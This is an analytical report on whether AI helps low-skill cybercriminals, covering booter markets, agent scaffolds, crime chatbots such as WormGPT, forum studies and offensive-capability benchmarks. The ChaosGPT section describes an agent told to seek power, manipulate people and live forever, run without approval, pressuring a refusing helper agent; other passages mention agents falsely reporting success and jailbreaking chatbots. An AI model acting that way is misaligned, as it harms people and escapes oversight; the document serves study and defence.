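Collier and colleagues held eleven interviews with people who ran booters and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Their interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance. Hosting companies kept banning the servers, payments went wrong, and customers who did not understand the product wanted help. Low-level moderators on criminal forums, who approve posts and remove spam, often earned about $20 a month. This work brought none of the respect that hackers give to technical skill, and people drifted away from it. One operator quit after nearly a year because it "wasn't challenging enough at all".

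The teams could have automated much of this, but most lacked the technical skill. If AI helps crime as a service, it may therefore do so first by automating suppliers' administrative work, which would lower their costs without making their customers more capable. Hughes and colleagues also regard the difficulty of automating dull administrative work as a main obstacle to growth in many criminal businesses.

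Competent server managers were hard to find, so new booters often resold the capacity of established ones. One provider told Collier and colleagues that 70% of his power came from other sites. Vu and colleagues could measure this dependence because smaller booters kept sending automated requests to their suppliers' seized websites. Ten suppliers had been receiving 97% of the requests. Exploit kits were similarly concentrated, and Paunch's customers could not keep Blackhole going without him. Thousands of unskilled users thus relied on a small number of people whom police could identify and arrest. The booter takedowns show that this dependence is hard to exploit, because police have to catch the largest suppliers together and before new ones replace them.

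### The baseline for agents

How much an agent helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could otherwise have rented. For less than $5 a month, a teenager can rent a service, with customer support, that knocks an opponent out of a game. An agent that had to arrange the same attack from scratch would be a worse choice. In 2012, someone who wanted malware on a few thousand random computers could pay for installations. Rented services handled standard attacks on large numbers of people well, so an agent adds little there except perhaps a lower price.

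Advertised prices leave out some of the difficulty. Collier and colleagues point out that buyers had to find an honest seller in communities full of scams, get an often expensive kit to work, and then cash out. Services that did everything for the customer removed most of the technical problems but not all of the others. The range of products was also narrower than "crime as a service" suggests, since suppliers offered only what they could sell many times.

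A break-in at a particular company was much harder to rent cheaply, because every network is different and the work has to start again with each victim. DarkSide left this work to its affiliates and tested them on it. If agents can do it for a beginner, the uplift is large, because the beginner previously had to hire a skilled person or learn the skills.

Agents also change who the supplier is. An amateur who uses a commercial model depends on an AI company, which can close the account within minutes. The company has every reason to do so, unlike Paunch, who made his living from such customers. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, is more like Mirai's source code after Jha posted it. Arrests cannot take it out of circulation, though somebody still has to keep it running.

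## How an agent scaffold works, and what ChaosGPT did with one

An agent needs a scaffold, also called a harness, whether its model is commercial or open-weight. The scaffold can be very simple. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a post from a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes a common design called ReAct, in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats.

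### The loop on a harmless task

Suppose someone wants 300 holiday photographs sorted into a folder for each month. She types this goal into an agent, which works roughly as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model her request, with a list of the tools the model may ask for, such as listing files or running a command.

2. The model replies with a proposed step, in this case a request to list the photographs.

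3. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the file names to a running record of the job.

4. The scaffold sends the whole record back to the model, which proposes the next step.

The last two steps then repeat. The model might write a short program that moves each photograph according to its date. If the program fails on 12 screenshots that have no date, the scaffold adds the error message to the record, and the model might then propose a separate folder for screenshots. When the model replies that the job is finished, the scaffold stops.

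The model has no memory between replies and works only from the record, so what the scaffold puts there matters a great deal.

Tools determine what the agent can affect. An agent that can only list files could describe the mess, one that can run commands could tidy it, and one with a browser and the owner's passwords could order prints. Many scaffolds ask the user to approve each action so she can stop a mistake before it happens, but she can usually turn this off and let the agent work unattended.

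A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long job may exceed that limit. The scaffold then has to shorten the record or drop parts of it. Some scaffolds also save notes in files or a searchable database, so the agent can look up what it did earlier.

A helper agent is a second loop that the first one starts, with its own instructions and record. It might work out where 40 of the photographs were taken and report only the answer, which keeps the main record short. Helpers can also take different roles. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a design in which one instance of the model planned, another acted and a third judged the results.

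### Where loops break

An agent can lose its goal when information drops out of the record. Starace had to remove the oldest tool results from some runs because the record exceeded the 200,000 tokens, or word fragments, that two of his models could handle. If the missing part explained why the agent had rejected an approach, the agent may try that approach again.

An agent can also repeat itself when the record is intact. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Kimi K3 designed a solution to a programming task, then sent the same faulty editing command four times. The scaffold cut the run off before the agent had written any code. The same design passed under two other scaffolds. Another scaffold set no time limit on commands, and 34 runs ended waiting for a final command that never finished. The model couldn't correct the problem because it never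 received an error message.

Small errors also build up over a long task. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and mistakes are never corrected, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, which is one reason modest improvements in a model can make long tasks suddenly feasible. Real agents do better because they can repair some mistakes. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined most closely, agents usually responded to a failure by diagnosing or patching it, and this worked in 116 of 133 cases.

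Mistakes that produce no error message are harder to repair. The photo agent might sort by the date somebody copied the files to the computer, put all 300 photos in the same month and report success. Li and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures came at the end, when the agent treated its own check as proof that it had finished.

### Auto-GPT

Toran Bruce Richards, a company founder based in Edinburgh, published Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The agent could browse the web, read and write files, run code and start helper agents. Auto-GPT was free to download, but OpenAI charged the user each time the agent called the model.

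Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist who told Fortune that he was mainly an investor and not a software developer, created a similar program called BabyAGI. His original version only produced text, and other people added the ability to act. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that people used these programs to find sales prospects, research products and prepare for podcasts. He pointed out that they could also run cyberattacks or frauds. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist he interviewed, thought the most immediate risk was an accidental bill from OpenAI.

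Auto-GPT was unreliable even at harmless jobs. It often forgot what it had already done and tried the same subtask again, and in one test it failed to find a public figure's email address.

### What ChaosGPT did

On 5 April 2023, six days after Auto-GPT came out, an anonymous programmer uploaded a video of about 25 minutes showing a modified copy running. He named it ChaosGPT and described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its five goals were to wipe out humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and live forever. He ran it in "continuous mode", without approving each step. The Quint quoted Auto-GPT's warning that this mode might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

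Auto-GPT displayed the model's output under headings such as "thoughts", "reasoning", "plan" and "criticism". The first plan was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about the results and include the weapons in a long-term strategy. The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. According to The Decoder, the model then concluded that it needed more power before it could have such a weapon, and that it should gain that power by manipulating people within the law.

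ChaosGPT then started a helper agent to do more research on weapons. The helper, which ran on GPT-3.5, replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to persuade it, failed, and went back to searching Google itself. Vice reported two tweets from ChaosGPT, one about the Tsar Bomba and one calling for the elimination of humanity.

A second video followed within a week. According to Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’*, the program wrote that destroying humanity might require "more power and resources, which I currently do not have". So it turned to manipulation, which it described as more achievable, and planned to read and answer replies to its tweets. In one answer, it told a critic that his efforts were futile and humanity was doomed.

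### Why it failed

Four things stood in ChaosGPT's way, and better AI would remove only one of them.

ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a weak model, although GPT-4 was already available. Its plans were poor even by their own standards. It was supposed to conceal its intentions, yet it tweeted that the masses were "easily swayed". GPT-3.5 ran both the main agent and the helper that refused to assist it. The most likely reason they behaved differently is that the main agent had its character and goals in every message, while the helper received only a request about weapons, but nobody tested this. A stronger model would have tweeted more subtly and made better use of its searches.

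Manipulation was the only goal with a workable first step. "Attain immortality" and "destroy humanity" gave the agent nothing to do next. The agent partly adjusted to this in the second video by dropping the impossible goals and pursuing manipulation, which it could attempt through its Twitter account. A better model might have made that switch sooner, but it would still have had no way to start on the other goals.

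ChaosGPT also had only a browser, some files, a Twitter account and the ability to run code. Even the smartest person could not have destroyed humanity with those tools, but they might be enough to break into one poorly maintained website. ChaosGPT's failure is therefore poor evidence about agents with small, practical goals, which are the kind a thief would choose.

The maker seems to have wanted an audience. He titled the video *ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity* and set up YouTube and Twitter accounts in the bot's name. Someone who meant harm would have had good reason to pick a smaller target and keep quiet. The maker was anonymous, so his motive can only be inferred from his behaviour, which fits a stunt much better than an attack.

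### The press and the aftermath

ChaosGPT got far more attention than its achievements deserved. According to Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT*, the first video had more than 119,000 views within a week, and the tweet about eliminating humanity had nearly 112,000. The account grew from 19 followers to about 2,600 in the five or so days between Vice's two articles. IFLScience reported more than 7,000 followers, and a forum post, *ChaosGPT* (2023), counted 9,778 by mid-April, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Press coverage must have produced much of this growth, giving the maker the audience they were apparently looking for.

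Most reporters did not take the threat seriously, even when their headlines suggested otherwise. Vice's second article concluded that "we do not currently have much to fear" and said the output echoed science fiction and social media posts. IFLScience called the attempts "pretty laughable" but added that they might become a concern as AI progressed. Futurism found the experiment worrying mainly because of the human motives behind it. The story probably drew more attention because Fortune had just reported that about a third of experts thought AI could cause a "nuclear-level" catastrophe.

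The model had received a villain's character description and wrote the sort of thing villains say in fiction. Reporters quoted this text as the workings of a mind, perhaps partly because Auto-GPT printed it under the heading "thoughts".

None of these accounts describes ChaosGPT doing anything beyond searching, saving notes, contacting its helper and posting. It survives mostly as a meme.

### What changed by 2026

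In 2023 a hobbyist had to install Auto-GPT in a programming environment, get an access key from OpenAI and put up with frequent breakdowns. By 2026 AI companies were selling coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the loop, tools and error handling built in, so the user could type a goal without building anything. These agents are made for writing software, but an agent that can edit files and run commands can do many other things on a computer. RAND's retest of novices used a coding agent, and the beginner who breached 14 companies used Claude and Codex.

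METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own default scaffolds, using the models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and found that the commercial products did no better. A beginner with a subscription therefore has a scaffold about as good as the ones METR's researchers use for testing.

The models improved as well as the scaffolds, so it is hard to tell from the history how much of the progress came from each. Auto-GPT would work much better with a 2026 model, and Claude Code would probably be nearly useless with GPT-3.5.

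### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

Security researchers disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more to what an agent can do. If the model matters more, a low-skill operator with access to a strong one gets nearly the full capability. If the scaffold matters more, he depends on someone else to build a good one, as an exploit kit's customer does. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) expect scaffolding to become what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers.

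In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a defended test network with no scaffolding beyond the ability to issue commands. Claude Mythos scored 80 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. When the testers gave Sonnet 5 an attack scaffold, it "rivaled" Mythos. The findings are no more precise than that and include no other model's result with the scaffold. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* adds that the firm released the ranking alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks.

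An earlier experiment supports this. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models with a custom toolkit fully took over 5 of 10 test networks and partly took over another 4, but failed almost completely without the toolkit. The researchers had built some of the tools with those test networks in mind. Much of the skill was therefore in the toolkit, which a beginner could not have written.

Newer models can do some of this without a special scaffold. A later Anthropic post, which RedGem reposted, describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeding on a minority of the networks with only standard tools. In the October 2026 update of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), three models reached the highest level of capability without any scaffold, whereas only Mythos had done so in the first ranking. The new leader, Claude Opus 5, took full control of the test network in every attempt.

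A related dispute concerns Mythos, which Anthropic presented as a leap in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small open-weight models on the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased and reported that they recovered much of the same analysis. He concluded that the advantage lay in "the system, not the model". Neither side is neutral, since Fort's company, AISLE, is a security startup and Anthropic is a model company. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the small models had been told which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. The objection is serious because most of the difficulty in a large program is knowing where to look. A scaffold could perhaps do that part by running a cheap model on every file, but Fort's result does not show that this would work, or how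 many false alarms it would raise.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend across about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits. The gain in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Companies with access to Mythos reported many more vulnerabilities, but they also had up to $100 million in usage credits to spend on the search.

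Gains from a larger computing budget are easy to mistake for gains from a better scaffold. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance kept rising with the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. A scaffold that lets an agent run ten times longer may therefore seem better designed when most of the improvement comes from the extra computing.

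### Tests that vary both

Controlled comparisons outside security are more informative because they run several AI models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 25,000 runs on scientific problems. The AI models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the differences in success that the study's statistical model could explain, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%. However, the study compared only two scaffolds, both basic loops, while its three AI models differed widely. The scaffolds varied too little for the study to find a large effect from them.

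Starace compared three more distinct scaffolds on GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the choice of scaffold moved the score by up to 28 percentage points on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most on those questions.

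The evidence from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, leans the other way. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores for the older model GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that the gap between a minimal and a full-featured scaffold narrowed as the Qwen models improved, though not smoothly in every family.

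Li and colleagues tested 22 pairings of model and scaffold on three sets of tasks. The table gives the percentage of 63 hard command-line tasks that each pairing completed. The last column gives results for the scaffold made by the model's own developer, which they tested for only two models.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
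| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 | 56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 | – |

Claude's score nearly doubles from the worst scaffold to the best, and whether it beats GPT-6 Astra depends on which one the tester picks. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 10% or below with all four scaffolds, and Kimi K3's highest score is below Claude's lowest. The scaffold seems to determine how much of its ability a model uses, within the limits of that ability.

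The choice of scaffold also affects cost, which matters to a hobbyist paying the bill. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it did worse. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks and found that the scaffold mainly affected cost. Kimi K3 needed twice as many tokens for each solved task in one scaffold as in another.

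None of these comparisons used attacks, so they can't settle the dispute about hacking. A better test would run strong and weak models in the same set of scaffolds against the same defended networks, with the same budget for every pairing. Booz Allen has results for models without scaffolds and at least one result with a scaffold. The important missing results are for Mythos and the weakest models with scaffolds. If an attack scaffold lifted nearly all the models to a similar level, the scaffold would be the main source of danger, but the table suggests that it would help only models that were already close, which would make the model the main source.

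For low-skill operators, the test would also need to separate ready-made scaffolds from those an expert builds for the purpose. SANS, a security training organisation, says that earlier models in a good scaffold could already do most of what Mythos does, and that Mythos mainly helps people who don't want to learn how to build one. That makes a much bigger difference to a beginner than to an expert. An expert can also publish an attack scaffold for beginners to download. Beginners would still have to get it running, and defenders could study it as they studied the Virus Creation Laboratory. Defenders would have no such kit to study if beginners instead used a stronger model in an ordinary coding agent.

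## Chatbots sold for crime and their use on cybercrime forums

In 2023, sellers on hacking forums began to offer beginners crime chatbots, which are chatbots advertised to criminals as having no restrictions. Unlike AI agents such as Auto-GPT, which could barely finish a harmless task at the time, these chatbots could not act for the buyer. Their appeal was that they would supposedly answer requests that ordinary chatbots refuse.

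### WormGPT

The best-known crime chatbot was WormGPT. A seller calling himself Last announced it in March 2023 on Hack Forums, a large English-language site, and put it on sale in June. *Hype vs. Reality*, a report by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, gives the price as €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for €5,000. In the advertisement, the seller promised that anyone could take up malicious activity "without ever leaving the comfort of their home".

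Krebs on Security (2023) traced Last to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. He was not a beginner, as he had already sold data-stealing malware on the same forum. He said that about 200 customers had paid for WormGPT and that he had done roughly a third of the work. It ran on GPT-J 6B, a small, free open-weight model. Morais conceded that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI", or from ChatGPT once a user had bypassed its safeguards, though he thought its advantage was a large dataset.

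SlashNext, a security firm, asked WormGPT for an email to trick an employee into paying a fake invoice and called the result "remarkably persuasive". Some readers of the Krebs article thought the email had all the usual warning signs of a scam. By then Morais was adding restrictions to stop WormGPT from discussing murder, kidnapping, ransomware or financial crime. Meanwhile, Last was telling members of a more serious criminal forum that WormGPT's malware would get past most antivirus programs. He stopped selling WormGPT on 8 August 2023, the day the article appeared, and blamed the publicity.

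Hughes and colleagues quote people who claimed to have developed a much-reported crime chatbot. The researchers withhold its name and reword all quotations to protect forum members, but the developers mention GPT-J 6B, so the product was probably WormGPT. In the reworded quotation, the developers admit it is "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and say anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT itself. By their own account, then, the product gave buyers no advantage over a free tool.

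In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) counted 84 payments, totalling $28,325, to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. The payments were made between 20 July and 12 September 2023, continuing for five weeks after Morais said he had stopped. Either he exaggerated when he claimed 200 customers or many of them paid some other way. Lin and colleagues paid through a WormGPT website and received nothing, and several forum members reported the same. Some of the money may therefore have come from people who never got a chatbot, whether they paid Morais or somebody using the WormGPT name.

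### What buyers of the imitations got

Imitations appeared within weeks. In late July 2023 a channel on the messaging service Telegram advertised FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkBERT for $90 to $110 a month, and DarkGPT for a single payment of $200. By August it had removed them all. Sancho and Ciancaglini doubted that any of the four was a new model, because building one customised model had taken the WormGPT team months. The two researchers found promotional material and demonstration videos, but no proof that any of the products worked. They guessed that the products passed customers' questions on to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts.

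Lin and colleagues tried to buy chatbots sold for crime. They searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 14 services for sale. They also found 198 projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can set up a customised chatbot. The study is known for its total of 212 "malicious services", but 93% of these were the projects on Poe and FlowGPT, some of which may have been stunts.

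The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, seven by paying and two as free samples. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious of their questions and refused to sell to them. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took payment and sent nothing.

At least six of the nine services ran on OpenAI's models, so their sellers depended on a company that forbade what they were doing. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three services stopped working. By March, only four of the nine were still available.

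To test quality, Lin and colleagues sent each service 31 malicious requests three times. When they asked for malicious code, between 5% and 67% of the answers, depending on the service, contained a program that would compile, meaning that a computer could at least translate it into a form it can run. Price was a poor guide to this rate, which was 22% for BadGPT at $120 a month and 57% for Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

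VirusTotal, a website that checks files against many antivirus products, flagged almost none of the code that compiled. Two security professionals read 30 samples and judged 26 malicious. A beginner could therefore get code that scanners did not recognise, as the Virus Creation Laboratory had offered in 1992. But Lin and colleagues warn that these scores do not measure whether an attack would succeed.

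Exploits written by chatbot services sold for crime mostly failed when researchers tested them. The researchers installed a call-centre program with two known vulnerabilities and asked the services for exploits. Of 50 attempts, 22 compiled, and none of those affected the program. About a third only printed a description of the vulnerability, and another third fetched the web page about it. Seven of 39 exploits worked against a practice program designed to be easy to attack.

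The services' phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) were also worse than what criminals already had. In an online test, 83 participants recognised 78% of them but only 69% of phishing emails from before ChatGPT. For fake websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The participants were generally suspicious, mistaking more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing, and they could not see senders' addresses or links. The comparison is still fair because the same conditions applied to both kinds of phishing email.

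Lin and colleagues write in their introduction that people with limited technical skills can now produce complicated attacks, but their own tests do not support this. The tests are also outdated, since the models behind the services date from 2023 or earlier. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* reports two newer products that used the WormGPT name and ran on far more recent commercial models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks that such products do let script kiddies run better campaigns than before.

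### Two scenarios from Cambridge

Online posts offer some evidence of whether buyers achieved anything with these products, or with AI in general. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels over 15 years. Hughes and colleagues searched this archive for words related to AI and discarded every thread that started before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

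There were too many threads to read closely, so the researchers grouped them by topic with software and read 3,203 of them in detail. They chose 600 of these at random, and an open-weight language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about programming with AI. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The random threads were essential. The threads the model chose were longer and more obviously relevant, but on their own they would have been "wholly misleading" because they made programming with AI look far more common than it was. The model also tried to label threads that described somebody overcoming an obstacle with AI, and it was wrong nearly every time.

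Hughes and colleagues set out two scenarios to compare with the evidence. The extreme one, named the Stand-Alone Complex after the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*, is one in which agents become good enough for one person to run a whole criminal business, a "crime-gang-in-a-box". That would change cybercrime as much as the move from selling tools to renting them did. People would still be needed because makeshift tools fail and the police respond, but their most valuable skill would be managing AI. Criminals would also compete harder for the same infected machines, servers and customers.

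The modest scenario is called Vibercrime, a deliberately silly name taken from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and accepting the code with little thought for its structure. In this scenario, the trade stays much the same. Skilled criminals save some time but lose part of it checking the results. More beginners enter the trade, and many of them offer shoddy products running on code they do not understand.

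A low-skill operator gains much more in the first scenario, where agents help with nearly every step from getting a capability to cashing out. In the second, they mostly help write code that many beginners could already download.

### What forum members did with AI before 2026

Members of cybercrime forums talked a great deal about crime chatbots. They asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and posted conversations in which a chatbot had agreed to discuss something illegal, usually in very general terms. Many reviewers did not find the products useful. Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that a novice had used one to learn a skill or build a working tool. Interest declined from early 2024, and members turned to jailbreaking mainstream chatbots, which the companies' safeguards made steadily harder.

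Mainstream chatbots were more useful, but mostly to people who could already program. One member had tried ten scripts for summarising his email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked first time. Many of the success stories similarly came from hobbies or ordinary jobs. Other members pointed out that a beginner "won't know what part of the code broke" and so can't ask the chatbot to fix it. When someone posted a method of disguising malware with a chatbot's help, a more experienced member replied that it would make a threat analyst's job very easy.

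Novices already had ready-made scripts, and Hughes and colleagues argue that a shortage of code never limited the growth of most criminal businesses. They also found that many newcomers come to the forums to learn from other people and belong to a group, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for either.

Members were divided over whether using AI made someone a skid. Some called it a lazy shortcut, and one warned that his own programming had deteriorated quickly. Others said only a skilled person could get anything worthwhile out of it. Both views preserve the high status of skill on the forums, so members may have had reason to play down what a beginner could do. Their mockery of novices' projects is therefore weaker evidence than the absence of working ones.

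Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents for the dull work of managing booters or botnets, and found nobody selling that kind of help.

AI had a clearer effect on trades that already relied on volume. Some forum members made money from advertising on websites filled with cheap text, much of it now written by chatbots. Google's AI summaries had reduced the number of visitors, so these members produced more pages to make up for earning less from each. Others sold chatbot-written e-books, often earning at most a few hundred dollars a week. Even these schemes took hours of editing and copying. One member guessed that if 5,000 people tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

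Romance fraudsters, who pretend to be in love with their victims or sell them fake sexual contact, used AI to write messages, clone voices and make fake videos. They also complained that they were losing customers because lonely people were now talking to chatbots directly.

Hughes and colleagues consider harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on hacking. In 2023 one advertiser charged a dollar per picture for fake nude images of any woman the customer chose. The customer needed no skill, and the harm did not depend on breaking into a system or making money from the break-in. This service resembles the booter trade more than WormGPT, since the buyer got a finished result.

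### Coding assistants from January 2026

In January 2026, at about the same time as the software industry, forum members began to adopt Claude in large numbers for programming. Hughes and colleagues drew a second sample for this period, which extended their collection to 175,290 threads up to 10 July 2026, and read 575 of the threads.

Most of the programming on the forums was ordinary work for illegal businesses, and little of it was specific to attacks. Beginners complained that they could not get anything useful out of the AI tools. Complaints about AI-written code too messy to maintain grew more common. In a typical thread, a member announced a project he had finished with AI, then complained that nobody would pay for it. Freelance work was becoming scarce and prices were falling. Some members supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual work. Others sold fake access to Claude,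 mostly to fellow members.

Agents did appear in the threads, but mainly for automating chores and running large numbers of fake accounts. Hughes and colleagues see "glimmers" of the Stand-Alone Complex in the bot operations and something close to Vibercrime nearly everywhere else. Wide adoption of the tools had not lowered the skill needed, and because using them had become normal, they gave nobody much of an advantage.

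This second sample is weaker than the first because the language model picked out 548 of its 575 threads, and this method, used alone, had exaggerated AI programming in the earlier years. The surge is probably still real, because mentions of Claude across the whole collection also rose rapidly in early 2026. The bias also supports the study on one point, since a selection that favours long discussions of AI programming should have turned up novices who succeeded, if they were posting about it.

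### How much silence proves

Beginners who succeed quietly leave no posts, so Hughes and colleagues rely on indirect evidence. If AI let novices do what only experts could do before, the researchers would expect forum members to boast about it and sell guides, tools and support, as members had done with earlier technologies. They found very little of this for AI and hacking.

The same members shared detailed advice on using AI for spam, fake accounts and romance fraud. This strengthens the argument, because it shows they were not hiding everything that worked. The researchers also cite a smaller study of 160 threads that security companies had gathered. It likewise found a lot of interest in getting around mainstream chatbots' safeguards and very little successful use of crime chatbots.

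Hughes and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Anyone can join the forums they studied, so the data exclude invitation-only groups, larger gangs and people who talk only in private. Some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. The people who profit most from AI have the least reason to say so, and people are bad at estimating how much a tool helps them. The researchers argue, however, that the forums are still large markets and that a real breakthrough elsewhere would have reached them by now.

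That reply works for products that criminals sell to one another, but less well for agents. Paid helpers gathered around Zeus because it was hard to use, whereas an AI company designs its agent to be easy to use and supports its own customers. In the study, when members asked for bots that could browse marketplaces like a human, others told them to use the mainstream companies' agents, and no local market developed. A novice who breaks into a company with an ordinary AI subscription might have nothing to sell, need no help, and never have joined a hacking forum. Hughes and colleagues themselves suggest looking at communities of AI enthusiasts.

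The silence is therefore good evidence that AI had not transformed the established criminal trades by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about individual beginners. The data also end in July, before the autumn 2026 cases in which low-skill operators reportedly used agents to break into companies.

### PromptLock

Security companies and the press often gave more dramatic accounts than forum users did. Hughes and colleagues note that the companies have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major phenomenon. The PromptLock case shows that an honest mistake can also lead to exaggeration.

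On 27 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware (ESET, 2025). Its researchers had found samples on VirusTotal and named the malware PromptLock. It used an open-weight model to write parts of its code while running. The press release described PromptLock as a proof of concept, and ESET had never seen it in a real attack, but the headline included neither fact.

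Doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues at New York University's engineering school built PromptLock as a research prototype called Ransomware 3.0. They wanted to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack even if the operator could not code, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. However, the people who built it were trained engineers, and nobody had tested it with a novice. It does not work outside the laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

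ESET added a correction on 3 September after the researchers got in touch. It accepted that PromptLock was a prototype but maintained that the samples were the "first known case of AI-powered ransomware". That claim is defensible if a program alone counts as a case, though most readers would probably expect a case to involve a criminal and a victim.

Even after the correction, Intel 471's *How AI and the human advantage beat tomorrow’s threats* (February 2026) repeated another security firm's list that includes PromptLock among the malware attackers are using in operations, though the report itself warned against exaggerating AI threats.

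### The claim about 80% of ransomware attacks

The data behind the most quoted number about AI and crime in 2025 could not support it. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". MIT's management school published the working paper in April. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

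The paper started with 2,811 ransomware attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024, labelled some gangs as users of AI, and counted every attack by those gangs as AI-enabled. This gave 2,272 attacks, or 80.83%. That total equals the sum of all attacks the paper lists for eight gangs, including 815 by LockBit. The calculation uses no evidence that AI played a part in any particular attack. By the same method, if one gang member used ChatGPT to correct the spelling in a ransom note, hundreds of the gang's attacks would be counted as AI-enabled.

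The labels were also doubtful. For the Akira gang, the paper cites a web page whose title describes Akira as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is after the period in question. Removing Akira's 314 attacks would lower the share to 70%. Siegel and colleagues also describe WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both spread in 2017 by conventional means. Intel 471 adds that the paper linked AI to Conti, a gang that disbanded before ChatGPT came out.

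Others repeated the figure in stronger terms. In September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Several heads of corporate security sent the paper to Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, as proof that he was wrong to play down AI's role in ransomware. He published his objections to it. MIT then withdrew the paper, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports, and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine.

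Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* reproduces a passage by Beaumont, who responds to break-ins for a living. He says that incident response companies still trace most incidents to stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and writes that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing." His evidence is much better than the study's, but it concerns how attackers got in. Responders can seldom tell whether an intruder asked a chatbot for help beforehand, so the true share of attacks involving AI could be well above zero. The attack records can't supply a better figure because they list which gang attacked but not how it prepared.

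## Controlled tests of novices with AI

Public accounts of beginners using AI are incomplete because those who fail rarely post about it, and those who succeed may have good reason to keep quiet. A controlled trial avoids this problem because the researchers see how every participant does. They also assign the AI at random, because people who choose to use it may already be more patient or better at programming than those who don't.

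### How a trial measures uplift

Researchers who study hacking typically use capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice tasks on deliberately vulnerable systems. Participants prove they got in by finding a hidden token, the "flag". An attack chain joins several of these tasks into one longer operation, and researchers can count either the people who finish it or the steps each person completes. Finishing the chain is closer to what an attacker needs, but counting steps picks up smaller effects because many more people get partway.

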